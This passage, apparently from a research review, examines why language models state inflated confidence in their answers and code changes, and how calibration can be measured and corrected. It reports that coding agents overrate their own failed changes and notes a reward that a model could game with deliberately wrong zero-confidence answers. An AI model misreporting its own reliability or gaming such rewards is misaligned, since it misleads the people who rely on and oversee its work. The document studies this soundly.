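| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
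| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Most of these estimates were far too high, and underestimates were much rarer. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. Someone who accepted every change with a high estimate would therefore accept a large share of the failures.

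The estimates made during the work look better on average, but they were hardly more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more on tasks the model went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). For the other two models, the change in confidence had no clear relation to the outcome. A manager who stopped tasks when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped some that were going to succeed as well as some that were going to fail.

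Seeing the finished work did not clearly help either. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before starting work than in the ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC before starting work was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75), and the interval for the ordinary review was 0.46 to 0.70. The level of overconfidence is much better established than the ranking of the methods. Calibration has improved in newer agents, but discrimination has not improved consistently.

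Asking for bugs instead of approval improved calibration more, cutting the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. One change that failed was a plausible one-line addition to a library catalogue's search code. An ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that it was correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of the results, and estimated 25%.

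A lower average estimate can improve calibration without helping to distinguish correct changes from incorrect ones, though, and Kaddour and colleagues checked for this. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points for correct changes and 12 for incorrect ones, so the search for bugs only lowered its estimates overall. The other two models lowered their estimates more for incorrect changes than for correct ones, Gemini 3 Pro by 18 points compared with 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 16 compared with 8. This suggests that they found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. The search also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

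Asking another company's model for a second opinion may not correct overconfidence. Before starting work, all three models agreed in 87% of cases about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence was 74% in its own changes and 51% in Gemini 3 Pro's, while Gemini 3 Pro was more confident in GPT-5.2-Codex's changes (91%) than in its own (72%). Both models were overconfident about both sets of changes.

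### Deciding whether to attempt a task

A model's estimate of whether it will succeed, made before it attempts a task, matters most when failure has bad consequences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, and had them attempt the tasks separately. The instructions warned that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". All the models were still overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker to the stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

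The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is (2p − 1) dollars, so a contract is worth accepting when p is above 50%. If a model estimates its chance of success at 73% when the true chance is 35%, its estimate implies an average gain of 46 cents per contract, but it loses an average of 30 cents.

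Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model would therefore earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or declining every one, and 50 cents per contract with perfect foresight. The models saw the results of their earlier attempts and were instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned considerably more with experience.

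These models mostly became more selective, rather than much better at recognising which tasks they would fail. Being selective helped because their estimates already partly distinguished the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Even after this experience, every model's average estimate stayed above 50%. Each model's decisions were largely consistent with its stated probabilities, in that it accepted contracts when the probability was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. So stated confidence seems connected to what a model does, and an inflated estimate leads to bad decisions as well as misleading the reader.

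The researchers had to turn off the models' reasoning in these two experiments because a model could otherwise solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before predicting the result. A third experiment allowed reasoning. In it, ten OpenAI and Claude configurations worked on 499 longer software tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others, in contrast to the LifeEval results.

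The Claude Sonnet models also became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Kaddour and colleagues instead saw estimates fall during the work. But they told a separate agent to inspect another agent's progress and look for signs of confusion, whereas here the agent doing the task assessed itself. The models and tasks also differed. An agent's confidence during a task may therefore depend as much on how someone asks for it as on how the task is going.

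### Revising an estimate afterwards

People usually learn something about their performance by doing a task, even if nobody tells them the score. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do the same, using a game like Pictionary in which players guess what a sketch shows. After five practice sketches with feedback, 164 people predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times.

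| Player | Prediction before | Correct guesses | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

People estimated their own scores more accurately after the game than before it, but both models' estimates became less accurate. People's average error fell from 3.0 sketches to 2.4, while ChatGPT-4's rose from 1.5 to 3.7. Gemini 1.5 Flash got fewer than one sketch in 20 right and then raised its estimate.

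However, the models' confidence in individual sketches separated right guesses from wrong ones about as well as people's did, with an AUROC of 0.76 for ChatGPT-4, 0.74 for Gemini and 0.79 for people. Gemini's figure means little because it had so few correct guesses. ChatGPT-4's confidence in single sketches was informative, but the total it gave was still much too high.

Models also estimated their own accuracy well when Cash and colleagues asked them to predict American football results and Oscar winners. ChatGPT-3.5 expected to get 67.1% of football games right and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. People were slightly underconfident about the games. For nine Oscar categories, Gemini 1.0 Ultra expected to name 6.1 winners and did, while people expected to name 4.3 and named 3.7. The samples were small (ChatGPT-3.5 made one set of football predictions a week for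 nine weeks), but the results are evidence against the idea that models are always more overconfident than people.

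## Why models misreport their own confidence

A model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates other text. A figure such as "95%" can therefore depend both on how people write about certainty in the training text and on anything in the model's internal state that relates to whether the answer is right. The figure is informative only if that internal state influences it. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this influence is often weak, some to do with how developers train models and others with what happens when someone asks for the number.

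### Training that rewards sounding sure

A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, usually with the help of human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. The language model then learns to write responses that get high scores. For a prompt x, the reward model R learns by minimising

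−log σ(R(x, preferred response) − R(x, rejected response))

where σ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Nothing in this formula refers to accuracy. If people tend to prefer responses that sound sure, the reward model will learn to score such responses higher.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. They took responses from a standard test set and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the same response appeared with a high score and with a low one, the reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence version, even if people had rejected the response.

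To find out whether the bias passes to the language model, the researchers corrected a reward model so that it preferred high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. They then trained Llama 3 8B with each reward model, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. These are averages of the paper's results on six sets of questions that the model answered directly, without writing out its reasoning:

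| Version of Llama 3 8B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary reward model, no prompts asking for confidence | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary reward model, some prompts asking for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Corrected reward model, some prompts asking for confidence | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The last two versions differ only in the reward model, so this is good evidence that a biased reward model can make stated confidence worse. But the second version's calibration error was no higher than the model's before preference training, partly because its accuracy improved on most of the sets, which reduces overconfidence even if the model states the same numbers. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of average stated confidence, and this suggests that confidence rose on all six sets, but by no more than 2 percentage points. It was already about 94% before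 preference training, so this stage can't explain most of the model's overconfidence.

Base models are overconfident too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured confidence in all four options, so its calibration errors aren't comparable with those above. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the chat versions when they were asked for a percentage, and 0.06 and 0.22 when confidence was taken from the probabilities of the answer letters.

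Training after the base stage therefore made both measures worse, though this comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the chat versions' other training. The base models' token probabilities matched their accuracy well, but their stated percentages did not. This may be partly because the models imitate how people express certainty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention this possibility, which comes from earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, but they did not test it.

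### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models also encourages unwarranted confidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, the expected scores are

guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

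"I don't know": 0

When a test scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", a model does better by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and 997 wrong, and still score higher than a model that admits it doesn't know. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the one that guesses. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), eight widely cited tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade this way and give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

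OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If correct answers scored 1 point, wrong answers −1 and declined questions 0, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

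If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, guessing is worthwhile above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, above 75%.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models would make false statements even if their training text contained no errors. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. The researchers prove a lower bound on base models' errors, which implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual tests give developers little reason to do this.

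The arithmetic is sound, but there is less evidence that grading causes overconfidence in deployed models. Vempala, one of the paper's co-authors, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The two OpenAI models also differ in many ways besides how often they decline to answer, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

The argument also concerns whether a model answers, not what confidence it states. A model could guess a birthday, add "I'm about 1% sure", and still get the point if the guess was right. Accuracy grading doesn't score the stated confidence, so it neither rewards an inflated percentage nor corrects one that is inflated for other reasons.

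### The same answer, presented as the model's own

Other explanations concern what happens when someone asks a model for its confidence. By then, the model has usually already given its answer in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this matters by showing models a question with an answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asking how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for every option of each MMLU question.

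The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, which the researchers call ownership bias. The table shows the average difference in percentage points:

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

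The difference varied widely between models. With stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen3. The bias also appeared on questions without answer options, including mathematics problems. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would produce the opposite bias. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right, since it would have given a different one if the answer were wrong.

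Their remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking how confident the model is in it. This requires no retraining and reduced the average ECE on MMLU by 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on the method. However, three of the four options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence in all of them would have improved ECE. The researchers found no clear difference between the confidence given to right and wrong answers, so the remedy may make a model less overconfident without showing which answers to check.

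Models can remain overconfident even when the answers they judge aren't presented as their own. Only one of the four options could be right, so the confidences for them should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments were also far too confident when they reviewed changes that a separate agent had made.

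### Confidence that hardly depends on the answer

A model's confidence in an answer should change if the answer changes. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested this in *ADVICE* with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, they collected several different answers, up to 30 for trivia questions, and had the model rate its confidence in each. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the possible ratings for different answers. This divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. For a large share of the pairs of answers, the divergence was below 0.1. The ratings also stayed high when the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless filler.

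So these models seem to have been rating something other than their answers, perhaps the question or the general situation of being asked. Explicitly telling them to consider their answers raised Gemma's AUROC on trivia questions only from 0.53 to 0.54.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a weaker version of the same problem in five open models. They replaced each model's answer with different ones and had the model write only the probability. The models gave correct answers just 5.6 percentage points more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they gave the correct answer less. The answer had some effect, since answers that belonged to a different question got only 18% confidence on average. But confidence also depended on superficial features. On trivia questions, one correct form of a name or phrase got 11.4 points more than another.

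Seo and colleagues consider this independence from the answer a primary cause of overconfidence. To test the idea, they trained models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the models would give the two answers different confidence. Gemma's ECE on trivia questions fell from 0.22 to 0.06, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77. After training, confidence also dropped when they hid the answer.

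This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training also taught the model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Any successful training of that kind would make confidence depend more on the answer. A simpler version, which pushed the confidences for the two answers apart without specifying which should be higher, also reduced Gemma's ECE, from 0.23 to 0.09. This doesn't prove the explanation either, because spreading out ratings that are nearly all high lowers their average, which reduces ECE in an overconfident model even if it is no better at recognising its errors.

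### What the internal state contains

When a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, the model may have no information about its accuracy, or it may have some but not use it. To find out which, researchers look at the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text.

A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total predicts something, such as whether the model will answer correctly, and then test the formula on new questions. If it predicts well, the activations contain the information in a fairly simple form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

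A probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy over repeated attempts. The cosine similarity between the two probes was below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions that predicted accuracy and stated confidence were almost orthogonal. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to orthogonal too, so these two had about as little in common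 as unrelated directions.

To test whether the confidence direction affects what a model says, Miao and Ungar used steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes. They subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence on the same questions. They then added a multiple of this difference, v, to the activations h:

h_new = h + α × v

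α sets how much steering changes the model's stated confidence and whether it raises or lowers it. On MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 48.5% without steering, 18.9% at α = −0.75 and 88.3% at α = 0.75. Steering also worked in chat models when the researchers took the steering direction from the corresponding base models, which suggests that further training leaves this mechanism largely in place.

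Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information they need to state their confidence accurately but fail to use it. To show this, they used the accuracy probe to set the steering for each question, which reduced Mistral 7B's expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems from 0.35 to 0.03. But the probe was trained on graded answers to find this information in the activations, and the model itself may have no comparable way of finding it.

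They also found that the relationship between accuracy and confidence depends on the request. With directions calculated from averages instead of probes, the cosine similarity between the two was up to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination". But in the prompt they print, the confidence comes before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. The effect therefore seems to come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from the reasoning itself.

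### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence may also be a fairly good measure of how ready a model is to stand by its answer, rather than of the answer's accuracy. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". The first stage did not mention this choice.

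Kumaran then calculated one AUROC for how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones and another for how well it predicted whether the model would commit to the answer. Across eight models, four question sets and several prompt versions, the AUROC for committing was higher by 0.16 on average. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. In the four models that did not reason before answering, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

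Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, even if it were purely an estimate of accuracy. Suppose a model commits to an answer whenever its confidence is above 60% and never otherwise. Its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly but correctness imperfectly, because some answers given with 80% confidence would be wrong.

To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of accuracy, the remainder should have predicted neither. This reasoning assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information about accuracy in the model's confidence. That is plausible for the four models that answered without reasoning, but less so for the reasoning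 models, where stated confidence often predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. A probe applied immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the second-stage prompt, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would commit to that answer. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran also took a direction linked to stated confidence, removed what it shared with token probabilities, and steered the model along the remainder. This changed how often the model said "I don't know". Kumaran could run this test on only one model because in Gemma 3 the directions for stated confidence and token probabilities were too similar to separate.

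*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an earlier study with a similar design, also found that stated confidence helped predict when four models would decline to answer, beyond what token probabilities could. This agrees with Barkan and colleagues' observation that models accepted or declined contracts largely in line with their stated chances of success.

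In Kumaran's experiment, stated confidence partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and all the models said "I don't know" more often when their answer was wrong. But a stated confidence of "90%" may mainly indicate that the model won't withdraw its answer, rather than that the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

### Are token probabilities more reliable?

Kim and Kang found that comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence depend heavily on how researchers make them. The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text that comes before them, and studies differ in which text they use. The earlier results may therefore not be enough reason for developers to show users token probabilities instead of stated confidence.

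Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. They read the token probabilities under two conditions, keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same and changing only the text before the answer. In one condition, that text was just the question. In the other, it was the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability.

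| Measure of confidence | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities after the question alone | 15% | 0.57 |
| Token probabilities after the full prompt | 73% | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | n/a | 0.70 |

Stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than token probabilities did in the first condition, but worse in the second. The measure with the lower expected calibration error changed between conditions in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instructions, and the effect also appeared in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. A threshold that a developer sets for accepting answers under one prompt may therefore not work under another.

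This sensitivity is less of a problem for Kumaran's results, because the models without reasoning chose from a list of options and Kumaran read the token probabilities at the point where they answered. When Kim and Kang used multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt affected AUROC much less and never changed which measure discriminated better. The sensitivity is a bigger problem for general claims that one measure is better calibrated than the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Miao and Ungar report an ECE of 0.68 for token probabilities on mathematics problems, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report 0.07 for the base model on MMLU.

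### Do the explanations compete?

The evidence for a causal effect is strongest where researchers changed one thing and stated confidence changed as a result. They did this with the reward model in Leng and colleagues' training experiment, with the presentation of the answer in the ownership experiments, and with steering. But steering shows only that a direction in the activations can change the stated number, not what normally determines it. Researchers also swapped the answer experimentally, and stated confidence barely changed. It is less certain that this is why models are overconfident. The probe results and Kumaran's comparison of AUROCs are correlational, and the argument about grading is mainly theoretical.

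The explanations are mostly compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. A reward model that favours high confidence regardless of the answer could teach a language model to state high confidence regardless of the answer. Probing the model would then show little relation between stated confidence and accuracy. Grading answers for accuracy would not correct this. But preference training can't be the only cause, since base models already overstate their confidence.

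The studies disagree about how much a model's internal state reveals about its accuracy. Before the model had answered, Miao and Ungar could already predict its accuracy well. Kumaran's probe for correctness was barely better than chance before the answer (AUROC 0.53) and reached only 0.66 afterwards. The models, questions and measures differed, so both results may be right. If Miao and Ungar's result is typical, models could state their confidence much more accurately by using information already in their internal state. If Kumaran's result is typical, even a model that used everything the probe could find would often fail to identify its wrong answers.

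None of these studies measured how much each cause contributes to overconfidence in the same model. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, though the ownership bias also appeared in GPT-5.2. Repeating the answer-swapping experiment on a single model before and after preference training would show whether that training makes the model's confidence independent of its answers.

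## What correcting stated confidence can and cannot do

A developer can correct a model's stated confidence without knowing why that confidence is wrong. The easiest way is to change the request, for example by presenting the model's answer as the user's, but this doesn't ensure that the size of the correction matches the model's actual accuracy. Other methods compare the stated confidence with grades for past answers or with the model's other answers to the same question. A developer can also use grades to train the model to state its confidence more accurately.

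### Recalibration on graded answers

Recalibration replaces a stated confidence with the success rate observed for past answers given at that confidence. If a model uses many different percentages, some of them will have too few past answers for a useful count, so developers usually fit a curve through all the graded answers. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve:

recalibrated confidence = σ(a × c + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × c + b))

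Here c is the stated confidence, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit the grades best. Changing b moves all the results up or down, and a sets how much a difference in stated confidence changes the result.

The system in the earlier example gave 60 answers at 90%, of which 45 were right, and 40 answers at 60%, of which 24 were right. The best fit is a = 2.31 and b = −0.98. A stated 90% becomes σ(1.10), or 75%, and a stated 60% stays at 60%. The curve also corrects figures the system hasn't used yet, so 80% would become 70% and 100% would become 79%.

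Correcting the stated confidence reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.58, because the 15 wrong answers given at 90% confidence move down to 75% together with the 45 right ones. As *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) points out, a rising correction curve can't improve discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because it never changes the order of the answers.

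Experiments also show that recalibration can reduce calibration error without much improving discrimination. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Platt scaling cut the ECE of the very small Gemma 3 1B from 0.687 to 0.030 on one set of questions. But the smallest models' AUROC was near 0.5, and the largest models reached only 0.63 to 0.66. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that recalibration reduced calibration error in all seven models tested, in one case by a factor of almost 11, but changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.003. When Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished code, the ECE fell to 0.01, but discrimination remained weak.

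If stated confidence has almost no relation to accuracy, the best value of a is close to zero, and the correction gives every answer roughly the same confidence, equal to the overall success rate. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), this happened with Platt scaling and a similar method, which often cut a version of ECE from above 0.40 to below 0.03 but tended to squeeze the confidence figures into a narrow range around the average. The corrected figures are accurate on average, but they are no more useful for choosing which answers to check than those of the system that always states 69%.

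Recalibration can require only a small amount of new data. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested a separately trained confidence estimator on subject areas that were missing from its training. Recalibrating it on about 100 graded answers from the new area cut its ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. The estimator was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the new area, and recalibration didn't fix this.

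### Agreement between repeated answers

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Sampling-based methods use this to estimate confidence. The developer collects, say, ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and uses the share in the largest group as the confidence estimate. This works on new questions because the answers don't need to be graded, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. With longer texts, a person or a program also has to judge whether two answers agree.

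Agreement between repeated answers measures how stable an answer is. Scattered answers are a good reason for doubt, since at most one of them can be right. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases "stably wrong", as opposed to cases where the wrong answers vary.

These cases can be common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family, which 53 members of a graduate course collected at 50 per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and from the AIME mathematics competition. The correlation between agreement and correctness was always positive, but only weak to moderate (0.20 to 0.59).

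On the science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions but less consistent. It reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Because the course members wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent without being more accurate.

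A model's repeated answers can all agree and still be wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two newer models trivia questions and then collected three more answers to each question. All three matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can turn on or off, so that everything else about the model stays the same. Each version answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, would be identical:

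C = Σ n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is how many of them gave the particular wrong answer a. If three of four wrong answers are the same, C is 6/12, or 0.5. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The increase also appeared when Althoubi compared only problems on which both versions had made at least two errors.

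However, reasoning also made the models answer correctly more often. The share of problems that a model got wrong at least five times out of eight fell by a factor of 2.7 with reasoning on. The two effects roughly cancelled for someone who takes the most common answer, but the remaining errors are harder to spot for someone who treats agreement between answers as evidence that they are correct. Althoubi cites an earlier study in which Tan and colleagues examined errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples. A detector based on how much the meaning of the answers varied had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.88 on errors that varied.

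### Training with a proper scoring rule

Unlike either of these methods, training can change the confidence the model itself states, if it rewards the model for stating its real chance of being right. The Brier score can serve as the penalty because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the real chance gives the lowest penalty on average. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.25 if the model states 90% and 0.21 if it states 70%. The trainer only needs to grade each answer as right or wrong, without knowing the real chance, because the penalties average out to these expected values over many similar answers.

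Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply this to the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible percentages just before it states one. If q_i is the probability of stating i%, and y is the answer's grade (1 or 0), the penalty is

Σ q_i × (y − i/100)², summed over i from 0 to 100

This is the average Brier penalty over everything the model might have said. Its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its real chance of being right. The researchers trained three small models this way on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts.

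Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the confidence together, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from the rewards they get. The Brier penalty would be a dangerous reward on its own here. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty at all. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for being right:

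reward = y − (c − y)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². The second term is zero when the stated confidence c equals p, and the first grows with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberate error stated with zero confidence earns nothing. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, the same answer would earn about −0.19 on average, so the deliberate error would be the better choice.

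The table compares results on HotpotQA with averages on other question sets, four for ConfTuner and six for Damani and colleagues' calibration reward. For ConfTuner, the first figure in each cell is for the model before ConfTuner training. For the calibration reward, it is for the same model trained with a reward only for correct answers.

| Model and method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
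|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ConfTuner | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ConfTuner | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B, ConfTuner | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, calibration reward | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.50 → 0.68 |

Unlike Platt scaling, training improved discrimination, and much of that improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions. Calibration carried over less well. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on the others. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar tasks often remains high, and that the model may still give high confidence to answers that contradict one another.

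The reward improved calibration much more than the instructions did. Telling the model trained for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Accuracy was slightly lower with the calibration reward (62.1% compared with 63.0%). But this version of HotpotQA may have made uncertainty unusually easy to recognise, since the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions.

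### Why training needs examples of low confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that, before training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They prove that the less often a model gives a particular figure, the less this training can change how often it does so. A model that almost never outputs "20%" therefore has little chance to learn when 20% would be correct.

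After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3 8B still tended not to state low confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stated confidence clustered at high values with this reward and three others.

Wang and colleagues' solution is to show the model equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. With the same reward, this reduced the average ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions.

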